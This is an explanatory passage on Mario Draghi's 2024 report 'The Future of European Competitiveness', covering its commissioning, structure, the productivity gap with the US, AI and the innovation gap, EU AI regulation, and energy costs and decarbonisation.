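# Mario Draghi's Report "The Future of European Competitiveness": Commission, Structure and Core Argument

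## How the report was commissioned, how it is organised and what problem it addresses

*The Future of European Competitiveness*, commonly known as the Draghi report, is a two-volume study of why the European Union's economy grows slowly and what the EU could do about it. Mario Draghi wrote it at the request of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), and the Commission published it on 9 September 2024. Draghi, an economist, had been president of the European Central Bank from 2011 to 2019 and prime minister of Italy from 2021 to 2022. He argues that the EU has fallen behind the United States mainly because its productivity has grown more slowly, and that the outside conditions that made this bearable have gone. He wants faster innovation, cheaper and cleaner energy and less dependence on other powers, which would require an additional €750–800 billion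 of investment a year.

### From the commission to publication

Von der Leyen announced the project on 13 September 2023 in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She named three difficulties for European industry in the year ahead: shortages of labour and skills, persistent inflation, and the burden of paperwork on small firms (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). Industry faced these while the EU was also asking it to lead the move to clean technology, so she had asked Draghi to look further ahead. She added that Europe would do "whatever it takes" to keep its competitive edge, a phrase Draghi had made famous during the euro crisis in 2012. She also addressed foreign competition, opening an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, noted European fears that American subsidies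 under the Inflation Reduction Act would draw investment across the Atlantic.

Draghi's contract as a special adviser ran from 3 October 2023 to 31 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Role of special advisers*. During the winter, he talked to the institutions that would have to act on his advice. Eunews (2024) reported that in February he told the EU's economy ministers to choose something and do it, because "you can't spend more time basically saying no to everything".

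Draghi first outlined the report publicly on 16 April 2024, at a conference on social rights in La Hulpe, near Brussels. In that speech, *Radical Change—Is What Is Needed*, Draghi (2024) said that the EU had organised its decisions and finances for "the world of yesterday". The ten sectors he was studying shared three needs: scale, which fragmented national markets prevent; public goods such as energy grids, which no country can supply alone; and secure supplies of minerals and skilled workers.

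At that point ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, expected the report in June, but it did not appear that month. Jean-Paul Garraud, a French member of the European Parliament, had already alleged in April that the text existed and that the Commission was holding it back until after the European elections. Von der Leyen replied in July that it was "still at the drafting stage", according to Bonini (2024) in *Von der Leyen*. MNI's *EC Mulls Draghi Report Release Date As Vote On Der Leyen Looms* reported instead that printed copies were waiting while the Commission worried about Parliament's secret ballot on her second term, due on 18 July. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the public record does not show which is right. Draghi presented the report to Parliament on 17 September, eight days after its release.

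### Advice without legal force

The report is not binding, so its influence is political. On its web page *The future of European competitiveness*, the Commission describes it as Draghi's "personal vision". Only the Commission can turn most of its proposals into draft EU laws, which Parliament and the national governments must then agree to. Chatham House's *Mario Draghi’s competitiveness report sets a political test for the EU* (2024) observed that the diagnosis was already familiar, and that von der Leyen meant to use Draghi's reputation to give her own priorities more weight. She wrote many of his recommendations into the mission letters of her new commissioners. The later discussion of finance and implementation covers how much has since become law.

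Draghi's choice of whom to consult drew criticism before his report was published. In May 2024 thirteen civil society groups signed an open letter, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Draghi report lacks transparency and risks capture by big business* (2024). They complained that he had met industry lobbies such as BusinessEurope while leaving out many other groups, and criticised his support for mergers in defence, energy and telecoms. After publication the Commission released a list of 236 contributions, made in writing or in meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Between the lines* (2024) reported that two lobbying watchdogs counted 157 from corporate organisations, about two-thirds of the total, and 12 from NGOs, trade unions and consumer and patient groups.

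The list itself may be inaccurate. It includes the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of green groups, but the Bureau told Soler (2024), in *Critics slam Mario Draghi's landmark EU competitiveness report as 'one-sided'*, that it had asked to meet Draghi's team and had taken no part. The Commission replied to the critics that Draghi was an independent adviser and free to choose his own methods. That reply addresses the procedure but not the imbalance. Still, a count of submissions measures only access. Testing the watchdogs' further claim that large parts of the report read like a corporate wish list would require comparing the texts.

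### How the report is built

The European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) comes in two parts. Part A, the strategy, has a foreword and six chapters: the starting point, the innovation gap, decarbonisation and competitiveness, security and dependencies, finance, and governance. Part B holds the detailed analysis. Ten of its chapters deal with sectors:

- energy
- critical raw materials
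- digitalisation and advanced technologies (broadband, computing and AI, semiconductors)
- energy-intensive industries
- clean technologies
- the car industry
- defence
- space
- pharmaceuticals
- transport

Five more chapters, on innovation, skills, investment, competition and governance, are "horizontal", meaning that they cut across sectors. Most chapters in Part B begin with the present state of the field, then give objectives and proposals. Draghi intends most of the proposals to be implemented quickly.

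Part A starts from three transformations that Europe cannot avoid. Europe must find new sources of growth as technology changes, bring down energy prices while it decarbonises, and cope with a less stable world in which it can no longer rely on others for its security. Each leads to one of the report's three pillars: closing the innovation gap, a joint plan for decarbonisation and competitiveness, and increasing security while reducing dependencies. Draghi ranks innovation as the most important.

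All three pillars rest on what Draghi calls building blocks. One is the Single Market, the EU's common area for the free movement of goods, services, capital and people. Draghi cites an estimate that its remaining internal barriers cost the EU around 10% of its potential GDP. He gives the subject no chapter of its own because Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, had covered it in a report to the EU's heads of government in April 2024. Much of Draghi's strategy depends on the Single Market working, but the systematic treatment of it is in Letta's report.

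Another block combines industrial, competition and trade policy. Draghi wants public support to go to sectors rather than chosen companies, and trade policy to be decided case by case. He would keep barriers low for American AI models and processors, which Europe lacks, and use tariffs against some subsidised imports. Where European producers have fallen too far behind to catch up, he would continue to accept subsidised imports, because foreign taxpayers are partly paying for what European consumers buy. The remaining blocks cover finance, including some joint borrowing, and governance, where he asks for closer coordination, lighter regulation and freedom for willing countries to move ahead of the rest. He thinks the EU can start without changing its treaties.

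### What Draghi means by competitiveness

Economists have long distrusted the word "competitiveness". The classic attack is Paul Krugman's *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994). Krugman argued that a country, unlike a company, does not go out of business when it cannot pay its workers, suppliers and lenders. He also argued that a trade surplus is not equivalent to a company's profit, since Mexico ran large surpluses in the 1980s because foreigners had stopped lending to it. Rich countries are one another's main customers and suppliers, so growth in one tends to help the others, whereas Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals.

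Krugman also tested whether success on world markets decided living standards. If it did, a country that was losing ground in those markets would have to keep cutting its export prices, and its purchasing power would grow more slowly than its output. In the United States, output per hour grew by 0.73% a year between 1973 and 1990, and the purchasing power of that output grew by 0.65%. Both had grown by nearly 1.9% a year before 1973, so slower productivity growth at home explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power growth. Calculations for Europe and Japan gave similar results. Krugman concluded that, for most purposes, "competitiveness" was just another way of saying "productivity".

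Draghi largely accepts this. In La Hulpe he brought up Krugman's article and said that Europe had seemed to prove its point after the debt crisis, when member states held down wages to compete with one another and weakened their domestic demand. Part A therefore makes productivity growth the core of a competitiveness agenda, because it raises living standards over time. Part A rules out a zero-sum fight for market share, the protection of "national champions" and wage repression.

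Draghi then adds two points that Krugman's definition leaves out. Productive firms can lose to rivals whose governments subsidise them or regulate them more lightly, and the EU may need to offset those advantages. Security also matters, since a sudden stop in trade can do great damage. These additions are defensible. Krugman himself allowed that a country could in principle lose through worsening terms of trade, when its exports buy fewer imports, as happened to Europe when the price of imported gas jumped after 2021. But the additions also bring back the language of rivalry. Draghi counts the fall in the EU's share of global technology revenues, from 22% in 2013 to 18% in 2023, among the signs of decline, but a share can fall while everyone gets richer, so the productivity figures support his case better.

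### How large is the gap?

In Draghi's headline comparison, the gap between EU and American GDP at 2015 prices grew from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. At purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for what money buys in each place, the gap was 12%. The per-head gap at PPP rose from 31% to 34%. Draghi attributes about 70% of the per-head gap to lower productivity, which he traces mainly to digital technology. The rest must reflect how many people work and for how long. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, gives slightly different figures, with a starting gap of 17% and a productivity share of 72%.

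The EU produces 12% less than the United States in total but 34% less per head, because its output is divided among about 440 million people, compared with roughly 335 million in the United States.

The other differences come from prices. Measuring output at 2015 prices removes each country's own inflation, so that only quantities change from year to year. This suits the study of growth, but the size of the gap in any one year still depends on the exchange rate used to convert euros into dollars. PPP replaces the market exchange rate with one based on the prices of goods. If a hamburger costs $6 in America and €5 in the euro area, the rate based on hamburgers is $1.20 to the euro, regardless of the market rate. Draghi warns in a footnote that the gap in any given year is "only indicative".

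Several economists think that claims of European decline go well beyond the evidence. Zsolt Darvas of the Brussels think tank Bruegel made this case before Draghi published, in *The European Union's remarkable growth performance relative to the United States*. He showed that comparisons in current dollars mislead because the euro rose from $0.92 in 2000 to $1.47 in 2008, then fell to $1.05 by 2022. At purchasing power parity, he found that EU output per head had risen from 67% of the American level in 1995 to 72% in 2022. Output per hour had been catching up since 2005, and Germans produced 1% more per hour than Americans but worked fewer hours. The Centre for European Reform's *Why Europe should not worry about US out-performance* made a similar argument about total output, though it conceded that comparisons of this kind understate American growth.

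| Measure of the EU's shortfall | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Draghi: total GDP, 2015 prices | just over 15% (2002) | 30% (2023) |
| Draghi: total GDP, PPP | not given | 12% (2023) |
| Draghi: GDP per head, PPP | 31% (2002) | 34% (2023) |
| Bruegel: total GDP, PPP | none (2000) | 4% (2022) |
| Bruegel: GDP per head, PPP | 33% (1995) | 28% (2022) |
| Centre for European Reform: total GDP, PPP | 2.9% (2010) | 4.4% (2022) |

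Draghi and Darvas both use PPP but disagree about the direction of the trend, probably in part because "PPP" covers two methods. One fixes the price comparison in a single year and then tracks the growth of quantities; the other compares prices afresh every year. This technical point became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. Krugman observed in *Challenging the Narrative of European Decline* that Europe falls behind the United States at constant prices but not at current PPP.

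Krugman's explanation, in *Modeling the US-Europe Paradox (Very Wonkish)*, uses two regions of equal size, America and Europe. Technology accounts for a share τ of world spending and is produced only in America. Productivity grows at a rate ρ in technology and not at all in other sectors. Since America is half the world economy, technology makes up 2τ of its GDP, so measured growth is 2τρ in America and zero in Europe. But technology gets cheaper for everybody, so real wages rise by τρ in both regions. If τ is 5% and ρ is 10%, America records growth of 1% a year and Europe none, while real wages rise by 0.5% in both.

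Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, replied that a series of current PPPs cannot measure growth because the prices used for comparison change every year. If a country doubles its output of computers while their price halves, the series shows no gain. Adjusted for each country's own inflation, output per hour grew by 0.85% a year in France and 1.93% in the United States, a difference that seven standard datasets broadly confirm. Krugman does not dispute that productivity has grown more slowly in Europe. The remaining dispute is over whether the flat line at current PPPs shows that Europe has kept up.

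Draghi's claim about growth in the volume of output is therefore well supported. It is less certain that Europeans have lost as much in living standards. However, Krugman's model implies that real disposable income per head should rise together in the United States and the EU, and by Draghi's figures it has grown almost twice as much in the United States since 2000. The 30% figure needs the most caution because it also reflects faster American population growth and an exchange rate. On Draghi's per-head measure, the gap was already wide in 2002 and has grown by only three points since.

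### Three lost supports

For most of this period, Draghi writes in the foreword, Europeans saw slow growth as "an inconvenience but not a calamity". More women took jobs and unemployment fell after the crises of 2008 to 2012, which kept incomes up while productivity lagged. Three conditions outside Europe's control also helped, and he thinks this old gap is urgent now because all three are fading.

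Growing world trade gave European firms customers they lacked at home. Between 2000 and 2019, trade rose from 30% to 43% of GDP in the EU but only from 25% to 26% in the United States, so Europe gained more from open markets and has more to lose as they close. World trade grew by 4.9% a year in that period, but when Draghi was writing, the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2% a year over the medium term.

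Russia supplied the EU with cheap energy, and its pipelines carried about 45% of the bloc's natural gas imports in 2021, the year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Draghi estimates that losing this supply cost the EU more than a year of GDP growth, and that governments also had to divert public money to energy subsidies and import terminals for liquefied gas.

Finally, American military protection let European governments keep economic policy separate from security and spend their defence savings on domestic priorities. When Draghi's report came out, the EU countries together spent about a third as much on defence as the United States.

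## The innovation gap and the place of AI in the diagnosis

Draghi ranks innovation first among his three pillars because easy trade, cheap gas and American protection are all fading, so Europe has to rely more on productivity for growth. Part A of the European Commission report also projects that by 2040 the EU's workforce will be shrinking by close to 2 million people a year. If output per hour keeps rising by 0.7% a year, its average since 2015, that will only be enough to keep GDP constant until 2050.

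Draghi argues that Europe's productivity fell behind in the mid-1990s because it missed the digital revolution. In his account, this happened because companies and investors stayed with older industries, since new firms could not grow large at home. He presents AI as both the latest symptom of this problem and a possible remedy.

### A gap made mostly of technology

Output per hour in the EU rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, and has since fallen below 80%. These figures use eleven long-standing members as a proxy for the EU and are in constant 2010 prices. The choice of price comparison affects them, as it does GDP comparisons, but Draghi's argument depends only on productivity growing more slowly in Europe than in the US, which Krugman and his critics both accept.

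To show that technology explains the gap in productivity growth between the EU and the United States, Draghi excludes the two main sectors of information and communication technology (ICT) from the figures (the manufacture of computers and electronics, and information and communication services). Without them, output per hour grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the EU between 2000 and 2019. Even that small difference may be due to the choice of countries, because the EU figure covers only ten western and northern members, and productivity in the whole EU grew 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points faster than in those ten. Outside ICT, the EU did better than the United States from 2013 to 2019.

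Adding the other members is a generous correction, since many of them are poorer countries that were catching up from a low base. Draghi admits that the method also has a flaw in the opposite direction. Digital technology raises productivity in the industries that use it as well as in those that make it. American finance and professional services grew quickly partly because they adopted digital tools widely, but the calculation counts none of that growth as ICT's contribution. European shops and wholesalers also did well, but partly by taking up online sales and stock-control systems that American firms had introduced a decade earlier. Technology therefore probably accounts for more of the gap than the calculation suggests.

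In Krugman's two-region model, cheaper technology benefits everyone wherever it is made, which raises the question of why Europe should make it. Part of the answer is that slow adoption in the service industries lowers Europeans' incomes, whoever built the tools. Draghi adds that a weak technology sector holds back innovation in related fields such as medicines, energy and defence, and that Europe needs some suppliers of its own for security and encryption.

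### The middle technology trap

In the 2000s, the three American companies that spent the most on research came from the car and drug industries. Software and hardware companies replaced them in the 2010s, and digital companies lead in the 2020s. In Europe, carmakers have dominated the top three throughout.

Companies in mature industries have few breakthroughs to pursue, so they spend less on research. Few new industries then appear, and investment keeps going to the old ones. Economists call this pattern the "middle technology trap". In the foreword to the European Commission report, Draghi writes that EU companies spent €270 billion less on research than American companies in 2021. EU firms account for 7% of research spending among leading software and internet companies, and American firms for 71%. No EU company worth more than €100 billion was set up from scratch in the past fifty years,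 while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion were.

This circle describes how an economy stays where it is, but not why nobody breaks out of it. Carmakers and drug companies once led American research too, until newcomers overtook them, so Draghi looks at what happens to newcomers in Europe.

### Why new firms do not grow

Europe has plenty of ideas but struggles to commercialise them. It filed 17% of the world's patent applications in 2021, compared with 21% for the United States and 25% for China. But only about a third of the inventions that European universities and research institutes patent reach commercial use. Draghi blames this partly on the lack of strong clusters, where universities, start-ups, large companies and investors work close together. The United States has four of the world's top ten clusters, China has three and the EU has none.

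Firms that get past this stage then need money to expand. Funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States and 40% in China. Draghi thinks much of this gap exists because European start-ups seek less money, though the usual explanation is that Europe has too few investors who will back risky companies. A start-up that expands into another member state meets different laws, taxes and regulators, which weakens its prospects and reduces its demand for finance. The most ambitious start-ups look to the United States for capital and customers. Between 2008 and 2021 Europeans founded 147 "unicorns", start-ups that came to be worth more than $1 billion, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

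The moves fit either explanation, since a firm that cannot find money at home will also leave. Draghi is not consistent about this. In Part B of the European Commission report, he writes that Europe's capital markets are failing to meet the needs of generative AI companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which is a shortage of supply. Both accounts may be true, because training AI models costs far more than starting most companies. But the distinction matters for policy because, if demand is the main problem, more public money for venture funds will do little until the Single Market works better.

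Draghi's remedies address each stage. He would turn the European Innovation Council, which funds new technology, into an agency like DARPA, the US military research agency known for backing high-risk projects. The council's main instrument for radical ideas had €256 million for 2024, compared with DARPA's $4.1 billion. Draghi also wants scientists and innovators to run the council instead of officials. He would double the EU's research programme to €200 billion over seven years, provided it focuses on fewer priorities and becomes less bureaucratic.

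Draghi proposes a new legal status for growing companies, the "Innovative European Company". A start-up that chose it would have one digital identity valid across the EU, could open subsidiaries without incorporating again in each country, and would follow common rules on company law and insolvency. The statute would cover only a few aspects of labour law and tax at first, so a growing firm would still face many differences between national rules.

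### AI as evidence, opportunity and strain

Draghi's most recent evidence of the gap comes from AI. Since 2017, about 70% of foundation models, the large general models on which other AI products are built, have come from the United States. American companies received 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%.

Newer data show no recovery. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), attributes 50 of the notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and two to Europe, one French and one British. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, so the count is not directly comparable with Draghi's, but the difference is too wide to be explained by selection alone.

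The Next Web (2026) reported that private investment in AI in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* put the EU above China on private investment, though far behind the United States. China still produced many more notable models than the EU. Chinese developers may have had state money that these figures leave out, but a lack of private capital is unlikely to be Europe's whole problem.

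Draghi also sees AI as Europe's second chance after the internet. He considers the cloud market largely lost, but he thinks AI is changing quickly enough for European companies to lead in selected areas. Europe hosts about 22% of the world's activity in autonomous robotics. His main hope is vertical AI, which is built for and integrated into a particular industry. Carmakers could use it to improve designs and predict demand for parts. He cites estimated gains of $60–110 billion a year in medicines and medical devices, but concedes that estimates for the whole economy are still uncertain. If European manufacturers depend on foreign models, however, foreign suppliers may take much of the value.

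The hope depends on businesses adopting AI. In 2023, 30% of large EU firms had done so, but only 7% of small and medium-sized ones. Larger firms can spread the fixed costs, and they have more data and more skilled managers. Europe has proportionally more very small firms than the United States, which Draghi again attributes partly to the fragmented market.

Adoption has since risen fast. According to figures from the EU's statistics agency in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), the share of firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Part B's target is 75% by 2030, but at the 2025 pace of 6.5 points a year the share would reach only just over half. Large firms were still more likely to use AI than small ones in 2024, at 41% against 11%, according to Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026), which draws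 on the same agency's data. It also found that manufacturers with AI used it mostly for marketing, sales and administration, whereas Draghi has in mind vertical AI on factory floors.

Finally, AI puts new strain on Europe's weak points:

- **Computing power.** The cost of training the most advanced models had doubled or tripled every year for eight years, and Draghi expected it to reach $10 billion per model by 2030.
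- **Electricity.** European cloud companies pay more for energy than rivals in the United States or the Middle East. A footnote in Part B cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's data centres would use over 800 terawatt-hours in 2026, double the 2022 figure. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres alone at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand.
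- **Chips.** European AI developers depend on processors from the American company Nvidia, which by Stanford HAI's count supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips.
- **Cloud services.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65% of the European market. The largest European provider has 2%.
- **Skills and jobs.** About 42% of Europeans lack basic digital skills, and higher salaries abroad draw specialists away. In one survey almost 70% of European workers wanted governments to restrict AI to protect jobs. So far employment shares have tended to rise in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Draghi warns that this may not last.

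### The AI proposals and their progress

Draghi gathers his proposals into a new law, an "EU Cloud and AI Development Act". It would build on EuroHPC, a joint programme that has set up public supercomputers in six member states since 2018. Three of them were among the world's ten fastest when he wrote. Scientists have been the main users. Draghi wants to add capacity for training AI models, link the machines with private computing centres and open them to small companies. A public centre could give a start-up computing time in exchange for equity options, royalties or dividends, and reinvest the returns. Public bodies would then be investing in individual companies, which fits awkwardly with his principle that support should go to sectors.

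The EU has gone furthest with this part of the plan. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* describes hubs that use the public supercomputers to develop generative AI. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for seven much larger "gigafactories" (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It hopes to raise over €10 billion of public money, including contributions from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). But only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, and the chips will still be American (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026). Even the full €30 billion would be little more than a tenth of private American investment in AI in 2025.

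To spread vertical AI, Draghi proposes an "AI Vertical Priorities Plan" for ten sectors: cars, advanced manufacturing and robotics, energy, telecoms, agriculture, aerospace, defence, environmental forecasting, medicines and healthcare. No single company can easily do this work. Testing whether AI could help a factory make a new product, for instance, might require a digital replica of the factory, its robots and its processes. Companies in each sector would therefore pool data to train shared models, with EU funding and protection from antitrust action. Research teams would compete to solve specific industrial problems, and the weaker ones would drop out each round, leaving the money for the best.

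The plan calls for companies to contribute data "freely", although their data may be what gives them an advantage over the other participants. Draghi also wants Europe's leading generative AI companies to cooperate systematically with "EU-wide industrial champions". Part A rejects defending national champions because doing so can stifle competition, and cooperation among a whole continent's leading firms carries a similar danger.

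Participants would also test products in "sandboxes", schemes that let companies experiment under a regulator's supervision. Each country has its own rules for these schemes, and Draghi wants to coordinate them. He also wants the EU to review its main AI rules about every three years, because the technology soon makes them obsolete.

He is more cautious about cloud computing, arguing that building European rivals to the large American providers would cost too much and divert money from more promising fields. He instead proposes a "sovereign cloud" for sensitive data, in which European companies would control security and encryption but could use underlying American technology. Public bodies across the EU would follow a single purchasing policy, which would give European providers a larger market.

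The Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress in mid-November. The proposal has drawn criticism from opposite sides. A US-based technology lobby called it discriminatory and said it would fragment the market (Peters, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, 2026). Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that the draft treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security, and so will probably preserve the status quo. If so, American providers have less to fear than their lobby suggests.

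### Regulation and what it leaves out

Draghi also blames the EU's own rules. He counts around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a threshold some leading models had already passed. Limits on storing and processing data make it costly to assemble large training sets, and member states apply the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, differently. Draghi thinks these costs favour large companies, often foreign ones, which can afford to comply.

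In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disputes the emphasis on regulation. She argues that America's lead rests on more basic legal and institutional advantages: deeper capital markets, a single large market and openness to foreign talent. The timing supports her argument, since the productivity gap opened in the mid-1990s, more than twenty years before the GDPR took effect and almost thirty before the AI Act.

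Critics of EU regulation reply that it burdens innovators, and CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) summarises their case. Rules that did not cause the old gap could still slow Europe down in AI. Regulation and market fragmentation also overlap as explanations, because differing national versions of the GDPR fragment the market. Still, most of Draghi's argument concerns capital, scale and industrial structure, and would hold even if the AI Act did not exist.

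The EU has eased the Act, mainly by delaying it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law appeared on 24 July 2026. According to the legal technology site ComplexDiscovery, the duties for high-risk AI systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the law gives companies more room under the GDPR to process data when checking for bias, a small example of the overlap that Draghi wanted to remove. But the law also bans more uses of AI and strengthens the EU's AI Office. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that the Act keeps its risk-based approach.

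In Part A's chapter on innovation and Part B's chapter on computing and AI, Draghi discusses the risks of dependence on foreign suppliers, lost markets and harm to workers. He also considers safeguards for fundamental rights and product safety, and sees an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards and lighter rules that encourage investment. But neither chapter discusses catastrophic risks from AI, such as people losing control of advanced systems or using them to cause mass harm, even though defence is one of his ten priority sectors. This omission affects his complaint about the AI Act's computing threshold. He considers the threshold's drawbacks but not lawmakers' reason for including it, which was to identify models that might pose "systemic risk".

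## Energy costs, decarbonisation and dependence on other countries

Draghi's second pillar, a joint plan for decarbonisation and competitiveness, starts with companies' energy costs. In Part A of the report, he writes that EU companies face electricity prices two to three times those in the United States and gas prices four to five times as high. Part B gives a wider range of three to five times for gas.

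The gap between European and American energy prices is older than the war in Ukraine. Europe has little gas of its own, and before the energy crisis it paid two to three times the American price for gas and up to 80% more for electricity. Even a full return to pre-crisis prices would leave European firms at a disadvantage. Production in energy-intensive industries has fallen by 10–15% since 2021. Industries that use a lot of gas make up only about 4% of the EU's GDP, but gas prices affect the rest of the economy through the electricity market.

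### How gas sets the price of electricity

In the EU's wholesale market, power stations offer to sell electricity, and the market accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. Under this system, called marginal pricing, every station whose offer is accepted receives the price of the last and most expensive one. Wind farms and nuclear plants cost little to run once built, so gas plants, which burn expensive fuel, are often the last accepted. In 2022 gas set the price 63% of the time, although it supplied only 20% of the electricity.

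As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a country needs 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a certain hour:

| Plants | Output | Running cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 40 MWh | €0 |
| Nuclear | 40 MWh | €10 |
| Gas | 20 MWh | €100 |

The country cannot do without the gas plants, so all three groups receive €100 per MWh and buyers pay €10,000. If the running cost of the gas plants doubles to €200 per MWh, the bill doubles to €20,000. Producing the electricity costs only €2,000 more, and the other €8,000 of the increase goes to the owners of the wind farms and nuclear plants.

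Under a two-way contract for difference, the government guarantees the wind and nuclear owners a fixed price, say €70 per MWh. When the market price is higher, they pay back the difference, which the government can pass on to buyers. At a market price of €100, they return €30 on each of their 80 MWh, and the buyers' bill falls to €7,600. At €200, they return €130 per MWh, and the bill is €9,600. The doubling of gas costs therefore raises the bill by 26% instead of 100%.

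The contract can also raise buyers' bills. If the market price fell to €40, buyers would have to top up the owners' income and pay €6,400 instead of €4,000. Contracts for difference protect against price swings, but they lower the average bill only if the fixed price is below the average market price.

Draghi wants to extend such contracts gradually to all renewable and nuclear plants. He also wants more companies to buy power directly from generators under long-term agreements, with public guarantees for small firms that lack a credit rating. He would keep marginal pricing for balancing the system from hour to hour, because it brings the cheapest plants into use first. More wind and solar power will not quickly end the influence of gas on electricity prices. Part B of the report projects that the renewable share of electricity will rise from 46% to 67% by 2030, but that fossil fuels will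 still set the price for about as many hours as in 2022.

### Taxes, permits, grids and gas buying

Higher generating costs explain nearly half of the gap in industrial electricity prices, according to an International Energy Agency analysis that Draghi cites. Taxes and carbon costs also widen the gap. The United States has no federal tax on electricity or gas use, and most states do not charge for carbon emissions. In the EU, power stations must buy permits for the carbon dioxide they emit, and the cost of these permits made up about 10% of the industrial electricity price in 2023. Draghi proposes a common ceiling on taxes, levies and network charges, but every member state must agree to EU tax laws.

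Slow permits delay cheaper power. Approving an onshore wind farm takes up to nine years in some member states and under three in the fastest. Draghi proposes assessing the environmental effects of building across a whole region once, instead of project by project, and letting a national authority decide if local officials do not answer in time. He would also allow temporary exemptions from EU nature laws, which conservationists have reason to resist. New wind farms also need power lines, and for every euro Europe spends on clean power up to 2040, it will need to spend about €0.90 on grids. Draghi wants a single permit procedure for major cross-border lines so that one country cannot block them.

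Europe is the world's largest gas importer, but its companies buy separately. In the summer of 2022 they bid against one another, pushing the European price to an average of €40 per MWh above the Asian price. Because of bottlenecks, paying more did not bring in more gas. Draghi wants joint purchasing, at least of liquefied gas, and long-term contracts based on production costs plus a margin. He also wants tighter limits on speculation in gas. But he concedes that Europe's bargaining power is greatest over pipeline gas, which sellers cannot easily send elsewhere. Exporters of liquefied gas can ship it to Asia, so they have little reason to accept a low price when Asian buyers offer more.

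Draghi expected gas markets to ease as new supplies arrived in 2025 and 2026. Instead, war in the Middle East pushed energy prices up again, which supports his warning about dependence on imported fuel. Xinhua's *Europe's drive for competitiveness gets tougher two years after Draghi report* (2026) reported that the EU's energy trade deficit widened from €71.3 billion to €101.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, giving the EU its first overall goods deficit in three years. The International Monetary Fund expected higher energy prices to reduce the euro area's growth in 2026 by 0.5 percentage points.

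### Clean technology from China

Draghi's lasting answer to expensive gas is clean power, but China makes much of the equipment more cheaply. Solar panels cost 35–65% less to make there than in Europe, and battery cells 20–35% less. Subsidies are one reason. Relative to GDP, China's support for clean-technology manufacturing has long been twice the EU's. Cheap imports would help the EU meet its climate targets but could ruin the European industries that were supposed to benefit from decarbonisation. Draghi cites a European Central Bank simulation in which EU production of electric cars falls by 70% if Chinese electric cars receive subsidies on the same path as solar panels did.

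Shutting out Chinese technology, as the United States has tried to do, would slow the energy transition and invite retaliation, which would hurt Europe more because it relies more on foreign trade. Draghi therefore distinguishes four cases:

| Europe's position | Policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its costs are too high to compete | Import, and let foreign taxpayers bear the cost of the subsidies | Solar panels (illustration) |
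| It wants the jobs, whoever owns the technology | Welcome foreign factories and use tariffs to offset subsidies | Cars (Draghi's example) |
| It needs the know-how and capacity in a crisis | Require local content and joint ventures with European firms | Battery cells (illustration) |
| It has an innovative edge in a young industry | Protect the industry until it is large enough, then stop | Electrolysers, which make hydrogen (illustration) |

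Draghi names an industry only for the second case, but his remarks elsewhere suggest industries for the others. He says the EU has already lost its solar factories but still has a technological edge in electrolysers. About half of the investment announced for European battery plants comes from foreign companies, mostly without joint ventures, so European manufacturers may learn little from it.

The Centre for European Reform's *Draghi's plan to rescue the European economy* welcomed this approach as an improvement on arguing for or against industrial policy in general. It doubted, however, that the EU would be firm enough when companies asked for help. Declining industries can present themselves as strategic, and protected industries seldom give up their protection voluntarily. The four descriptions set no measurable threshold for judging which industries are strategic.

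The car industry shows what happens when climate and industrial policy are not coordinated. The EU decided that all new cars must have zero tailpipe emissions from 2035, but it did not launch its alliance to build a battery industry until 2017. China had been developing the whole supply chain since 2012, and Draghi judges it a generation ahead in almost every aspect of electric cars. Between 2015 and 2023, European carmakers' share of Europe's electric car market fell from 80% to 60%.

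### Does decarbonisation make Europe more competitive?

Draghi argues that decarbonisation can help European industry by lowering energy prices and creating products to sell. Lower prices are plausible in the long run. In 2023 wholesale electricity was cheaper in Spain than in Germany, which he attributes to Spain's more varied mix of sources. But high gas prices will keep electricity expensive until at least the mid-2030s, and the new grids will need funding in the meantime.

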